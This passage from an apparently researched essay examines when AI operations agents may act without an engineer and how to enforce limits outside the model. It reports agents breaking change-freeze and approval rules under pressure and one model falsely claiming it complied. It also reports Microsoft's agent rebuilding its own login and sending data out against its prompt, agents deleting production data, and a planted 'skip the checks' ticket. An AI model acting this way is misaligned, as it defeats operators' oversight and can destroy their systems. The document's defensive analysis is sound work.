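| Chance that it is wrong | 5% | 30% |
| Harm if it is wrong | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected harm if the agent acts at once | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of waiting for a person | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| What the agent should do | Act | Wait |
| Wait at which the two costs are equal | 2.5 minutes | 30 minutes |

Whether the agent should act without an engineer depends on the time of day. At night the same outage might cost $200 a minute. Waiting 12 minutes for an engineer who is on shift would then cost $2,400, and the agent should leave even the rollback to the engineer. If the engineer is asleep and needs 40 minutes, waiting would cost $8,000 and the agent should roll back.

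The calculation makes several assumptions, and some of them matter a great deal:

- **The person makes no mistakes.** Suppose the engineer would also choose the wrong failover 10% of the time. Waiting then costs $24,000 + 0.10 × $200,000 = $44,000, which is still less than $60,000. The agent should act only if the engineer is wrong more than 18% of the time.
- **The person really decides.** An engineer who merely approves the agent's proposal, and stops 13.6% of the wrong ones, leaves about $52,000 of the $60,000 in expected harm. With the wait, the total is about $76,000, more than if the agent had acted alone. An approver has to stop at least 40% of wrong failovers to justify a 12-minute delay.
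- **A correct repair ends the outage.** If the rollback does no harm but cures only half of the outages in which the agent tries it, acting early saves $12,000 on average instead of $24,000. That still exceeds $5,000.
- **The team knows the error rates.** By the formula for clean records, 11 successful rollbacks without a failure are enough to show a rate below 24%, where acting and waiting cost the same. For the failover the limit is 12%, which takes 24. Few companies fail over often enough to collect 24 real cases, so they would have to rehearse.
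- **Money measures the harm.** A 1% chance of permanently losing every customer's records isn't a $10,000 problem just because somebody valued the records at $1 million. The company may not survive it. The comparison should therefore cover only actions with a tested way back, or with a loss that the company has agreed in advance to bear.

The choice between waiting and failing over should depend on the remaining wait. If the first engineer hasn't answered after 12 minutes and the next needs another 40, waiting will cost another $80,000, and failing over becomes the better choice. But a lack of response isn't approval, so the agent may fail over at that point only if the team decided beforehand that it could. The team would do better to call both engineers at the start.

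The agent can also call the engineer at once and use the 12 minutes to gather evidence, do a dry run of the failover and take a smaller step, such as turning away some requests so that the rest succeed. If the smaller step halves the cost of the outage, the wait costs $12,000. If the evidence lets the engineer decide in five minutes, the wait costs $10,000 even without that saving.

### Whether only autonomous action speeds recovery

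Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that, at Google, AI-generated hypotheses cut the time to stop the harm by 10% and AI-generated dashboards cut it by about 44%, with engineers still making the decisions in both cases. These results contradict the argument, often made by advocates of autonomous agents, that only agents that act alone can shorten an outage because people are the bottleneck.

The 10% figure is more reliable because it comes from a controlled comparison. The 44% may depend on which incidents the dashboards support. The dashboards draw on more than a hundred specialised troubleshooting tools that product teams have written, so they probably cover the best-understood faults.

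If the same percentages applied to the shop's 12-minute wait, the cost of waiting would fall from $24,000 to $21,600 or about $13,400, depending on which percentage is used. The comparison is rough because Google measured whole incidents. With the better tools, the agent should still do the rollback itself, but there is a stronger case for leaving the failover to a person. Good investigation tools therefore mean that an agent needs to act alone in fewer situations.

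Google's main argument for autonomy, though, is scale rather than speed. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want to keep the cost of operations steady even if AI quadruples the number of code changes. If incidents also quadrupled and engineers handled each one in 44% less time, they would still spend 4 × 0.56 = 2.24 times as much time on incidents as they do now. With the 10% improvement, they would spend 3.6 times as much. On those assumptions, agents that only advise engineers can't keep the workload steady, so either agents have to handle the routine incidents or changes have to become safer.

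Google hasn't published a comparable time for incidents that AI Operator resolved alone. Autonomous rollbacks are very likely faster when they are right. Whether they shorten outages on average depends on how often they are wrong and how long the damage lasts, and nobody outside Google can calculate that yet.

### Emergency actions that a team can approve in advance

During an outage there may be no time to review an action carefully, so a team should review and approve emergency actions in advance. An action qualifies for advance approval if there is a tested way to undo it, it affects only a limited part of the system, and it passes the comparison above. The approval should name the action and the measured conditions under which it applies, rather than give a general instruction such as "do whatever restores service".

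The table is a worked example for the online shop, assuming that each action has passed the shop's tests.

| Action | Condition for acting without a person | During a change freeze | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a feature flag | The team has tested the shop with the feature off | Holds | Next working day |
| Roll back the latest release | It removes nobody else's later changes and leaves the database's structure alone | Holds | Next working day |
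| Restart one web server | The others have room, and the agent has restarted no more than two in this incident | Holds | Weekly sample |
| Drain a faulty cell | The other cells will stay within capacity at the highest load expected | Holds, with a larger safety margin | Next working day |
| Fail over the database | Nobody has answered, and the expected wait exceeds 30 minutes | Holds only if the team has recalculated the limit | As soon as engineers are available |
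| Delete data, change the database's structure or weaken a security setting | None | Refused | None needed, but the team looks at why the agent tried |

Weakening a security setting belongs in the last row, even though an engineer can reset it in seconds, because any exposure in the meantime can't be undone. For example, an agent might restore a broken login page by turning off the password check, and strangers could read private data before anyone turns it back on.

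A hard freeze normally suspends an agent's standing permissions. The freeze column makes an exception, so the freeze has to list the repairs that remain allowed. Freezes make sense for changes that can wait, and a repair during an outage can't. Suppose that during a sales event the outage costs five times as much per minute, a wrong repair does five times as much harm, and the engineer needs 24 minutes instead of 12. Waiting then costs $240,000. A rollback has an expected harm of $25,000, so the agent should act, by a wider margin than on an ordinary day. The failover has an expected harm of $300,000 and should still wait, though acting immediately would cost 1.25 times as much as waiting, compared with 2.5 times on an ordinary day.

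An approval for emergencies also needs a reliable definition of an emergency. In the FCA's sample, emergency changes made up 3–5% of all changes, but some firms labeled almost 20% of theirs as emergencies. If the label lets a change skip approval, people in a hurry will use it, and an agent may do the same after reading "urgent, skip the checks" in a ticket that an attacker wrote. Google's software requires an agent's action to target an open incident. That protects against abuse only if the agent can't open the incident itself, so a person or an alarm with a fixed threshold should open it.

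The reviewer should be someone other than the engineer who approved the action in advance. They should use the system's own records to check whether there was a real incident when the agent acted, whether the conditions of the approval were met, and whether the service recovered because of the action or would have recovered anyway. The last question is the hardest to answer and the easiest to skip, and a team that counts every recovery as a success will overestimate how effective its agent is.

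Reviewers should also record any harm the repair caused separately from the original fault. The FCA found that 1.5% of emergency changes led to a new incident, slightly less than for changes in general, even though emergency changes got quicker approval. It suggests the rate may be low because an incident was already open for the problem. Damage from the repair could have been counted as part of that incident. The same could easily happen when an agent restarts a server during an outage and loses customers' shopping baskets.

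If a review finds that the conditions weren't met, the action should need a person's approval again until the team has fixed the check. The team should also watch how often the agent uses its emergency approvals. If they rise from 3% of its changes to 20%, either the shop is breaking more often or the alarms are opening incidents too easily.

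## Enforcing the limits outside the model

Every approval a team gives in advance depends on conditions, such as enough spare capacity or an open incident. The team can write these conditions into the agent's instructions, or it can have ordinary software check them before each change. The choice matters most when an unmet condition would stop the agent from finishing its task.

### Requests and limits

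A rule in a prompt is text that the model processes along with the task, the logs and everything else it has read. It makes forbidden actions less likely, but the model still chooses the command, and the rule can't block it. A limit is a rule that the infrastructure enforces. If the hosting provider's interface rejects restarts during a sale, a restart fails whether the agent overlooked the rule, got the date wrong or followed an instruction that an attacker had planted in a log.

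*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls the use of prompts to enforce limits "Pretty Please" enforcement. Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, thinks it is popular because it is easy, since any rule can go into a prompt. One of the paper's examples is the deletion at Replit, where the freeze existed only in a chat.

Software can enforce a rule only if the rule is precise enough to test. For example, it can enforce "no restart may leave the other servers above 80% of capacity" but not "be careful at busy times." Some rules will never be that precise, and a prompt or a second model may be the best available way to enforce them. Software limits can have bugs too, but engineers can look for them by sending forbidden requests, and the same request gets the same answer every time.

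### How often agents break written rules

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents break a workplace rule to finish a task. It tested 12 open models, which anyone can download, in seven fictional organisations with internal documents, chat and work tools. In each of 97 scenarios, a user assigns an ordinary task and leaves. The agent can complete the task only by breaking a rule that the user has no authority to lift, so it should do the permitted part, stop and report. In one version the rule is in an internal document that the task refers to, and in another the user states it in the task.

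The researchers ran each version with and without pressure to finish. To apply pressure, they instructed the agent in its prompt not to stop until the work was complete, and used software to send it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. Ordinary code then checked whether the agent had changed what the rule protected.

| Rule | Runs that broke it, no pressure | Runs that broke it, under pressure |
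|---|---|---|
| Any rule, in a document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| Any rule, stated by the user | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Approval, change-window or review rule, in a document | 28.6% | 50.9% |
| Approval, change-window or review rule, stated by the user | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The agents nearly always knew the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the document violations under pressure, the agent had opened the rule before it first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 of these violations, the agent wrote the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. Agents most often broke the rule by trying an emergency option after the normal route was blocked.

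The averages combine models with very different results. Without pressure, six of them broke document rules in 50–66% of runs and the other six in 0.5–6.2%. Under pressure, the rate ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. GLM 5.3 broke none of the approval and change-window rules, but it was tested on them in only 28 runs under each condition, and 28 runs without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of about 10%.

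These rates apply only when a rule blocks the agent's goal, which happened in every scenario but is much rarer in ordinary work. Lee and colleagues also didn't test any proprietary models. Still, change policies and freeze calendars are usually in documents, where the agents followed rules least often. Copying the relevant rules into each task is easy and reduced violations, but didn't eliminate them.

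A team can't rely on the agent to report its own violations. Gemma 4 26B claimed to have complied in 12 of the 20 violations that a second model examined.

The wording of a rule also affects how often agents follow it. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) examines rules in a file that developers write for coding agents. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 followed 78.0% of direct instructions but only 64.2% of instructions phrased as conditions. Nearly all limits on production changes are conditional ("restart only if...").

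In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a firmly worded rule, but its compliance fell to 34% when the researchers added a low penalty for breaking it.

Agents also skip required steps. In *Harness-IF* (2026), coding agents broke 20.8% of rules that forbid or cap something and 23.8% of rules that require an action. An instruction to take a backup first may therefore be no safer than an instruction not to delete.

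Agents may not be more careful in production unless a rule requires it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of operations task with deliberately vague instructions. The agents could act without approval, and they acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction placed the target in a contained environment and 64.0% when it placed the target in a shared or production one. How clearly the instruction identified the target did make a difference. When it named the exact target, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and no broader than necessary, compared with 8.6% when the target was most ambiguous. Two of the three models tested were small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, so larger models may do better.

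Correcting an agent after an accident isn't reliable either. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, describes an agent whose Terraform changes destroyed an application's user accounts. After the developer complained, a later change would have deleted the accounts again.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a test of a gate, written in ordinary code, that checks each action against recorded data and refuses any that would break the rules. On tasks that included changing flight bookings, agents tried to break the rules in 3% to 24% of runs, depending on the agent, and the gate stopped every attempt. With an early version of its rules, the gate also refused 4 of 55 correct changes in one set of tasks, but none of 49 in another.

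### The decision procedure

A policy check for production changes has to test several conditions in a set order, because the later ones depend on what the target is. The sequence below is a worked example, not a published standard.

1. Find the exact identifier of everything the action would change, including any address in its arguments.
2. Look up the tier of each identifier in the inventory. Anything missing counts as production.
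3. Classify the action as a read, a change with a tested way back, or a destructive change.
4. Compare freezes and windows with the time at which the action would finish in the worst case.
5. Read the headroom, open incidents, changes in progress and remaining error budget.
6. Allow the action, ask a person, or refuse. The strictest answer from any step decides.
7. Repeat steps 4 and 5 immediately before the action starts, since conditions may have changed while it waited.
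8. Watch error rates and response times afterwards, and undo the action if they get worse.

If information is missing at any step, the software should ask a person when one could supply it or reasonably accept the risk. If approval wouldn't make the action any safer, the software should refuse.

Suppose the online shop's checkout service runs as ten copies, each able to handle 200 requests a minute. It has a slow memory leak, and an agent proposes to restart it before the copies run out of memory. The restart replaces two copies at a time, leaving eight that can handle 1,600 requests a minute. A restart normally takes 15 minutes, and the slowest so far took 25. The shop has already tested this restart and lets the agent do it alone if every check passes.

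| Step | Staging | Production, Tuesday 09:30 | Production, peak of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and tier | Two copies, listed as staging | Ten copies, listed as production | Ten copies, listed as production |
| Kind of action | Tested restart, no data lost | Tested restart, no data lost | Tested restart, no data lost |
| Freezes and windows | None apply | Deployment hours end at 16:00, the slowest restart at 09:55 | Hard freeze, no exception for restarts |
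| Headroom | No customers to serve | At most 700 requests a minute expected, so 900 to spare | 1,900 requests a minute, 300 too many |
| Incidents and other changes | None | None | None |
| Error budget | Doesn't apply | 60% left | 20% left |
| Answer | Allow | Allow and notify | Refuse, and call the engineer |

In staging the check is quick, but it still has to look up the target, in case the agent has the wrong environment.

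On the quiet morning, the software reads the load again before restarting each pair of copies. If another release has taken one copy out of service in the meantime, the headroom falls from 900 to 700, and the restart can still continue. If the load figures stop arriving, the software treats the headroom as zero, pauses the restart and asks an engineer. Nobody can bring back the old processes after a restart, but the software can stop after the first pair if the new copies don't work. The other eight would carry the load until an engineer looks at the problem.

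At the peak of the sale, two conditions fail. The freeze alone would make the software ask an engineer, who can grant an exception. The lack of headroom makes it refuse, because an engineer's approval doesn't create capacity. The agent can still propose a safer plan, such as adding two copies and then restarting in pairs. That would keep ten copies working at any time, enough for 2,000 requests a minute, with 100 to spare. Adding copies is also a change, so the engineer has to approve it under the freeze and check that the database has enough connections for them.

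If missing data makes the agent stop, an outage that damages the monitoring system will block its repairs just when the shop needs them, so somebody still has to be on call.

### Google's actuation service

Google has built much of this procedure into Actus, a service that stands between its agents and production. AI Operator can't run scripts on production directly. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Actus gives it a filtered list of permitted tools, such as draining traffic or adding capacity. The agent submits one action for evaluation, and Actus fills in missing parameters and turns the request into a concrete plan.

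Before running the plan, Actus does a dry run, confirms that the action targets an open incident and checks for other actions in progress. If the agent asks to act alone (L3) but the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus lowers the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. After running the plan, Actus keeps checking the infrastructure to see whether the fix worked.

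The automatic downgrade is a good design because the agent loses only its permission to act alone, and the engineer can still use its diagnosis and plan. But safety then depends on the person who approves the plan, so it matters that Google's capacity check applies to people as well as agents.

Engineers can also use a "red button" to pause every agent action under way, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission everywhere. Withdrawing L3 is the mildest option because agents can still propose fixes. The button covers problems that checks on individual actions can't detect, such as a hundred restarts that each look reasonable but together are taking a service down.

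A pause button depends on someone noticing the problem and pressing it, and it has to work on a congested network. Pausing can also do harm. For example, if an agent has drained a cell and is about to return it to service, a pause leaves that capacity unavailable. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't describe how engineers resume or reverse half-finished actions, and a team that copies the idea would have to work out how to do so for each kind of action.

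A smaller company can make a simple version. Podala Narasimha recommends a single, rehearsed procedure that revokes the agent's identity, shuts it down, cuts its network connections and ends its open sessions.

### Tools that other teams can use

Podala Narasimha's framework for Kubernetes has two checkpoints. An agent gateway receives every tool call and sends the agent's identity, the tool and its arguments to a policy engine, which allows, holds or denies the call. Kubernetes then applies an admission policy, a set of rules that every change to the cluster must pass. The second checkpoint also stops an agent that bypasses the gateway and contacts Kubernetes directly with a stolen credential.

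In his example, errors rise in a checkout service and the agent proposes a restart. The gateway holds the call because the service is in production, and an engineer approves that exact call. The admission policy then checks the change as Kubernetes applies it. His sample policies check where the service runs and what the arguments are, but not the time or the load, so they would treat the restart the same way on a quiet day and during a sale.

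The samples need some work before use. The admission policy applies to the agents' own identities, but in this architecture separate tool servers make the changes, so a team has to add those servers' identities to the policy. The policy also covers running programs but not disks, so it would not have stopped a deletion like the one at PocketOS. The agent's access rights would have to prevent that.

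Teams that don't use Kubernetes, or want to control releases as well, have several other tools.

| Tool | What it can test | What it can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gateway | Agent, tool, target, arguments and approval | Changes that bypass it; load, unless other software supplies the figures |
| Kubernetes admission policy | Who is making the change and what it contains | Changes outside Kubernetes; whether the service has headroom |
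| Protected environment in GitHub | Whether a named reviewer has approved the release | Load; changes that don't go through GitHub |
| Deploy freeze in GitLab | Whether a release falls in a freeze | Load; release jobs that nobody has configured to respect the freeze |
| Sync window in Argo CD, which applies merged changes to Kubernetes | Time, and which application or cluster | Load; changes made directly to the cluster |
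| AWS Change Calendar | Whether a period is open or closed for changes | Everything else |
| Short-lived credential | Agent, target, permitted operation and expiry | Load; whether the operation is a good idea |

The freeze tools go by the time and don't account for system load, and some are easier to bypass than they look. AWS Change Calendar doesn't block anything by itself, so the software that makes a change has to check the calendar first. Argo CD can allow manual releases during a freeze, and a release that an agent starts may count as manual. GitHub can stop the person who started a release from approving it, which is worth turning on when that person's agent wrote the change.

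A team should also find out whether its freeze tool checks only when a release starts. If it does, a 25-minute restart that begins one minute before a freeze would run 24 minutes into it.

Narrow credentials can enforce some of these limits. In Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft gives the agent's tools a placeholder instead of a real credential. A proxy outside the agent's reach exchanges the placeholder for a single-use credential that is valid for one tool call, one destination and one operation. An agent that found such a placeholder in a file could not use it. Expiry times need more care, because a credential that expires during a database migration can stop it halfway.

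None of these tools runs the whole procedure. The gateway is the natural place to connect them because it receives the arguments and can query the calendar, the inventory and the monitoring system before it responds. This works only if agents have no other way to change production.

### Where enforced limits fall short

A permitted action can still be unwise. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that policy can forbid arguments known to be bad but can't judge whether a permitted restart will help. *SRE-Marathon* sends every change through a policy layer and still has to count changes outside the affected part of the system. The procedure above would allow a restart on the quiet morning even if the real fault were in the database.

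Tier labels and capacity figures also go out of date. One remedy is to date every entry and treat it as missing if nobody has confirmed it in, say, 90 days. The agent will then ask more often, but its requests will show the team which entries need checking.

Rules also conflict, sometimes within one design. Podala Narasimha's table of permissions lets an agent make changes in staging if it notifies someone, but his sample gateway policy refuses restarts there because it has no rule allowing them outside production. The table allows deletions in development with approval, but the sample admission policy forbids agents to delete a workload anywhere. These samples are illustrations, and both errors are on the safe side, but a company with dozens of policies will have others that aren't. Letting the strictest rule win prevents most accidents caused by conflicts, but it makes checks that already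 refuse too much refuse even more.

People work around rules that get in their way. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off their agents' approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents then deleted production tables. The tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so no harm resulted, but nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting a customer table. The case is anonymised and does not show how common such incidents are.

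If a gate refuses 4 of every 55 correct changes, an agent that makes 40 correct changes a day will be wrongly refused about three times a day, and somebody will soon look for a way to switch the gate off. A team should therefore review refusals as carefully as accidents, correct the rules quickly, and let engineers grant exceptions that expire. It should also count the changes that reach production without passing the gate. The emergency override needs its own check, because it was the way agents in *Unfinished-Bench* most often got around a rule.

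### Microsoft's case for restricting the environment

Mehta (2026), in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, makes the broadest argument for enforcement outside the model. Mehta manages engineers at Microsoft and draws on a year of running Azure SRE Agent in production. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent will eventually do the wrong thing, because an attacker misleads it or because it makes a mistake.
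2. Instructions can't guarantee what it does, and it can get around any control within its reach.
3. If people approve every meaningful change, they are still operating the system, one click at a time.
4. Teams should therefore put the controls where the agent can't reach them, and can then give it more freedom.

Two incidents at Microsoft are good evidence for the second step. In an early test, the agent's GitHub access token expired. The agent read the source code of the software that controlled it, rebuilt the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for itself. Another time, it had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it sent the image to a free service on the internet. Its prompt prohibited this, but the network allowed it. Neither incident involved an attacker. The agent's code now runs in a small virtual machine, separate from the software that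 controls it, and can connect only to approved destinations.

The fourth step is weaker. When Microsoft's agent shut down a virtual machine before finishing its safety checks, it had valid credentials and used a permitted route, so better isolation would not have prevented the shutdown. For such cases, Microsoft is building an independent guard that scores the operation, the target and the evidence before an action runs. Microsoft calls the guard the least settled part of its design. If the guard relies on a model's judgement, it will make mistakes, as Claude Code's classifier does.

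Microsoft still requires approval for every production change, so its own systems don't yet show that a better environment makes autonomous changes safe. It also hasn't published incident rates from before and after the redesign. One action that its boundaries blocked through one tool was still possible through another.

Mehta is right that better models make mistakes rarer without reducing the damage each one does, but expected harm depends on both. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, every model worked in the same environment, yet under pressure one broke the documented rules in 1% of runs and another in 90%. With the second model, a gap in the limits would soon cause an accident. A team should restrict the environment wherever it can state a precise rule. For everything else, it still needs a model that rarely tries the wrong thing and an engineer who can refuse.
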